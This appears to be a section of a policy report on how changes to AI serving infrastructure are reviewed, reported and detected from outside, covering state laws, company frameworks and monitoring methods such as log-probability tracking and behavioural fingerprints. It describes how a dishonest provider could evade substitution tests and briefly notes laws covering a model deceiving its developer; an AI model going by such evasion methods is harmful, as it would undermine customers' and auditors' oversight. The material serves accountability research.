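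The duty to report incidents would rarely apply to infrastructure faults. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which are mainly cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm, or of a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A cache fault that made a model answer a few hundred more harmful requests a day would not qualify unless something much worse followed. OpenAI's internal incident plan covers more incidents than the reporting laws do, so its staff could investigate such a fault, find the root cause and correct it without having to tell any authority.

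New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, so providers should expect much the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a modified model. The effective date could matter for a change that spans it. If the provider started the release plan for its 8-bit cache on 10 December 2026, it would finish the wider rollout on 2 January and still be holding its spare accelerators in reserve at the end of January. It should keep the test results and approvals from December, since somebody may ask for them under the new law.

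Illinois's SB 315 will add outside audits from 2028. If the auditors compare what a company did with what its framework promised, the usefulness of the audit will depend on how specific the framework is. For example, an auditor can check "we repeat the refusal tests before changing a number format" against the company's records, but has very little to check if the company only promises to reassess the model "as appropriate".

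The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and creates no legal duty to review changes to serving infrastructure. Some companies have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators would be well placed to examine the cache, because they could compare the change record, the test results and the running stack, which no accountant or regulator normally sees together. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they get access to the infrastructure that serves released models, or only to new models before launch.

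### The requirements compared

The table shows how each requirement applies to a serving change such as the 8-bit cache in December 2026.

| Requirement | Trigger | Internal decision-maker | Outside check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A change in deployment conditions that makes an existing report inapplicable, or evidence that safeguards are failing | Safety Advisory Group on scope; leadership on safeguards | Third-party tests if OpenAI considers them warranted | Voluntary |
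| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A noteworthy change to a mitigation described in a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Review of procedure about once a year; expert review of some reports | Voluntary |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Any change to a system within the audit's scope | Whoever the company authorises to approve changes | Independent accountant, usually by sample | None in itself; customers may require it by contract |
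| ISO/IEC 42001 | A planned change; a new risk assessment if the change is significant | The organisation's management | Certification body, if the organisation seeks a certificate | None in itself; customers may require it by contract |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | The provider; for OpenAI, its Irish company | AI Office | The Act is binding; signing the Code is voluntary |
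| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, under the test in its own framework | State attorney general, who can seek penalties | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None yet | The developer | State authorities | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No audit yet | The developer | Outside auditors from 2028 | Binding, with audits from 2028 |
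| White House accord and evaluator pledges | No legal trigger | The company | Embedded evaluators, as far as the company gives them access | Voluntary |

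## What outsiders can detect

Few rules require a provider to tell customers about a new cache format, so customers have to rely on the provider's documentation and their own measurements.

### What a pinned name promises

A developer chooses a hosted model by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. Others identify a snapshot, one fixed version, and choosing a snapshot is called pinning. Anthropic said in an older edition of its *Models overview* documentation that it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, and it recommended specific versions for production.

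Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, as it stood in late November 2026, states that the weights stay fixed for as long as a model ID exists and that an updated version gets a new ID. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and updates to them occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

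Anthropic used to promise more. On an earlier page, *all models*, it described snapshots with the same date as identical on every platform and told developers they could rely on stable performance. In August 2025, however, the routing error affected far more Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform than on Amazon's. The new wording is more accurate but gives customers less to hold the company to. It's also unclear in places. Anthropic says it never updates the "configuration" of an existing ID, yet classes sampling logic as infrastructure that may change, and it doesn't say how large a minor difference can be.

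OpenAI's promise covers behaviour as well as weights. On its *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page, OpenAI says snapshots let developers lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". But the page's list of snapshots and aliases has only the undated name gpt-6-astra, so a customer can't tell from the list whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Other names clearly move between versions. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and in late 2026 OpenAI warned users of one model that its underlying snapshot would be "regularly updated".

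Providers give much better notice when they retire a model. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers get at least six months' notice for a generally available model and three for a specialised variant, but may get only two weeks for a preview. On 11 June 2026, for example, the company announced that it would remove GPT-5's original snapshot on 11 December. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these notice periods, and the periods don't apply when a provider changes the kernel or chip behind a model name that stays in service.

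### Tracking log probabilities

Customers who want to know about such changes can look for them in the model's outputs. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap method for services that return log probabilities. They send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Since these fluctuate anyway, they repeat the request and compare averages. With āᵢ for token i's average log probability in each period and n for the number of tokens seen, the difference is

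S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

If a token is missing from one response, they assign it the lowest log probability in that response.

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. The program pools the responses from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and calculates S for each split. If 8 of 1,000 random splits give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.008, and the two periods probably differ.

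In the laboratory, the team tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92 percent of the time, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Sending one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test based on 100 algebra questions, which did slightly worse. The team made all 290 versions by fine-tuning the weights, deleting some or adding noise to them. These are model updates, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method detects a new kernel or number format.

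### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The team then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by a particular provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Two of the changes affected free endpoints whose paid versions showed the same change, so there were probably fewer than 37 separate events.

The researchers had no list of actual changes to check the detected ones against, so they asked some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't identify what caused a change. In one case, on the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer.

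Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the sample contained more of them. But open-weight models also seem to have changed more often. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, closed models had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years (0.27 per endpoint per year), while open-weight models had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years (1.08 per endpoint per year).

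The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate there would have been about six, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 0.3 percent if changes occurred independently. Changes probably aren't independent, because one company's endpoints share infrastructure, but large shifts still seem to have been rarer at OpenAI than elsewhere.

The field study could miss small shifts because it was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. The team compared each day's 24 responses with the next day's instead of using a permutation test, and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Pape and colleagues found that switching engines typically moved the top token's log probability by less than 0.01. Less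 likely tokens can move further, but many ordinary engine upgrades would still produce an S well below 1.0.

An 8-bit KV cache would probably escape detection too. A one-letter prompt puts almost nothing in the cache, so the first output token might not change. Any damage would appear later in long conversations.

Most services can't be monitored this way. Of the 710 endpoints that responded to the researchers on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23 percent) returned log probabilities. Access can also change. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made the one-token method more expensive there, though it still worked on OpenAI's own interface.

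### Services that return only text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use near-ties to detect changes from text alone. Suppose two tokens lead all the others, and the first has a score g higher than the second. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

If the two tokens' scores are equal, each token appears half the time. If a change then gives the first token a lead of 0.01, its probability rises to only 50.25 percent at a temperature (T) of 1, but to 99.995 percent at T = 0.001. At very low temperatures, a tiny change can turn a mixture of two answers into the same answer nearly every time. A prompt with a clear winner is almost useless for detecting small changes, because they don't change which token wins.

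The method, B3IT, finds near-ties by sending each short prompt three times at temperature zero and keeping the prompts that produce more than one answer. It found such prompts on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. The monitor records 50 answers to each of up to five prompts, then sends each prompt three more times at every check. Even if nothing has changed, the three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so with five prompts, at least one would appear to have changed in 76 percent of checks. To avoid false alarms, the researchers averaged the results and counted only changes that lasted at least four days, which would have excluded a fault like the one that degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

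In a 23-day test of B3IT, daily monitoring of 53 endpoints found eight persistent changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. This confirms that the method works in practice, but it's weak evidence that B3IT can find a quiet change to the infrastructure, because the provider had replaced the whole model and announced it.

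*Behavioral Fingerprints* comes closer to that. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which sends a service 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into vectors and measures the distance between the old and new sets. If X and X′ are old answers to a prompt and Y and Y′ new ones, the distance is

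E = 2 × average|X − Y| − average|X − X′| − average|Y − Y′|

The last two terms subtract the ordinary variation within each set. The monitor adds the distances for all prompts and applies a permutation test. It also accumulates evidence over several checks, so a small change can eventually raise an alarm.

The team deliberately changed a model it hosted itself. The monitor took one check to detect a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers or a switch of inference engine, but 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. These are the most relevant laboratory results for serving changes, but the paper reports only a few examples.

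In December 2025, the monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is the clearest case in which outsiders detected an infrastructure change and the provider explained it. The monitor also raised an alarm at nearly every check of one model on DeepInfra in November 2025, while the same model showed no change on the service run by its developer, Moonshot. The constant alarms could have come from frequent changes or from a varied but unchanged pool of servers.

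| Method | What the service must return | Requests per check | Confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 an hour, compared in groups of 24 | None |
| B3IT | Text, at very low temperature | 15 | Model replacement at Together AI |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Hardware switch at Parasail |

Some of these researchers have a stake in their results. Three of Stability Monitor's developers work at Project VAIL, which runs the monitor and a public website of its results, so they have a reason to show that instability is common. The report of Parasail's confirmation also comes from them. The two Chauvin papers come from French universities and research institutes, and both acknowledge public grants. Li and colleagues argue that one model name can stand for several different services. They work for the company behind AI Ping, which routes requests among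 providers and supplied their data. Their finding that routing saves money supports the company's business. They didn't test whether the providers served the same weights.

### Can a customer prove a substitution?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which a customer pays for one model and suspects that the provider is serving a cheaper one, perhaps the same model with its weights at lower precision. The customer has to show that the answers come from a different distribution than the advertised model's, even if the provider is trying to hide this.

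Text classifiers can tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time. But classifiers trained to separate four models from their 8-bit versions were right only about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were also close. Llama-3-8B scored 62.8 percent on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 62.3. A statistical comparison of answers detected some quantized models, but a provider could evade it by using the quantized model for only a fifth of requests. Asking the model what it was didn't help, because models can rarely report their own precision.

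Honest services also differ from each other. The team ran two models locally with greedy decoding and compared their answers to 100 questions with those from several commercial services. None matched exactly. Log probabilities revealed more, but the customer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison and can't get one if the model is closed. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and use the real model only for those.

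Later work has made some progress. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces another statistical test and tries it on quantized models, but according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), it assumes access to log probabilities. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that text can reveal 4-bit weights, depending on the prompt and the model. The paper estimates the number of requests as

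m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the chance that one of its answers gives it away. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute and 5 percent of its answers are recognisable, a customer needs about 600 requests for a 95 percent chance of catching one.

In 13 of 16 settings, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected a substitution at least 69 percent of the time when a different model produced 10 percent of the answers. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest services. It achieved this by treating differences in temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts as legitimate. This makes sense for investigating fraud, but it means the method is designed to ignore several kinds of serving change.

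These results weaken the 2025 conclusion that text can't reveal quantization, but a provider determined to deceive could still recognise the tests. B3IT and log-probability tracking don't need a trusted copy of the model because they compare an endpoint's outputs with its earlier outputs. They can show that a service has changed, but not that it was originally serving the advertised model.

Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most promising solution. These are protected areas of a chip that can produce signed evidence of the software and weights in use. The protection reduced throughput by about 3 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model handling 64 requests at once. If the provider agrees to supply this evidence, it could also reveal a new version of the inference engine, but it wouldn't show whether the new version was worse.

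### What a customer can do

Customers usually need only to find out whether their application still works, not to prove what changed. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting limits for each kind of risk as part of what they call a "production contract". Customers would run each test several times and review or block an update when any group of tests falls below its limit. For example, they might require database code to pass 95 percent of its tests.

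The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The team entered its 25 prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, which doesn't show exact version identifiers or let users fix the sampling settings. Most of its comparisons were between differently named models, so they don't show that any one model changed without notice. The paper also cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023, and says this happened without a version change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study explicitly compared different versions.

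A gate also works only when the customer can choose whether to adopt a change. A company can test a new model ID before adopting it, but it can't block a kernel that its provider has already installed. If the kernel causes a problem, the company has to detect it and switch to something else, so it needs to prepare in advance.

The customer should first freeze a set of tests, including the prompts, settings and model ID, and keep it outside the provider's systems. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who stored tests there had to move them. With 200 tests and 5 percent disagreement between runs, the smallest drop a customer can reliably detect is about 4.4 percentage points, according to the paired formula for benchmark tests. Strict requirements are easier to check. For example, if the output has been valid JSON 5,000 times in a row, three failures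 in one morning are worth investigating.

The customer also needs a record of accepted behaviour, with saved answers, scores and their normal variation over at least a week. Without it, nobody can tell whether an odd answer is new. Running a cheap detector every hour, and the full test set only when the detector finds a difference, costs much less than running all the tests all the time.

A customer can prepare a fallback by testing a different model in advance, or the same model on another cloud. Using the same model requires fewer changes to prompts and would have helped during Anthropic's 2025 routing error, but it wouldn't help with a fault that the platforms share.

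Large customers can negotiate for notice of changes as well. A provider that makes hundreds of serving changes a month is unlikely to announce them all, but it could agree to report changes to number formats, default settings and safeguard classifiers. The contract could also give the customer access to log probabilities and set a deadline for the provider to investigate a reproducible regression. Smaller customers probably can't get these terms, so they have more reason to keep a fallback ready.

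### Alarms and internal reviews

An outside alarm doesn't show that a provider skipped its review. Parasail had a good reason to change its hardware, and its engineers may have tested the replacement carefully. A provider that improves its kernels every month and reviews each change could cause more alarms than one that neglects its software for a year.

Stable test results don't prove that oversight is good. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, as at Anthropic in early August 2025, a monitor that sends 24 requests a day has an 82 percent chance of having none of them misrouted that day. Tests of the API can't reveal a fault in a separate product such as Claude Code, and a one-letter prompt doesn't test the threshold of a safeguard classifier. OpenAI found a sampling bug and some underperforming hardware in Codex in the same months that its 19 monitored endpoints appeared stable.

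Outside measurements would be more informative if someone could compare them with the provider's change records. An auditor could look for a record matching the date of each alarm, then check who approved the change and which tests it passed. If there is no record, either the alarm was false or somebody changed the stack without recording it. The auditor would also learn which recorded changes raised no alarm. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't discuss suspected changes with outside researchers, so this comparison probably needs an auditor bound by confidentiality or an evaluator working inside the company.
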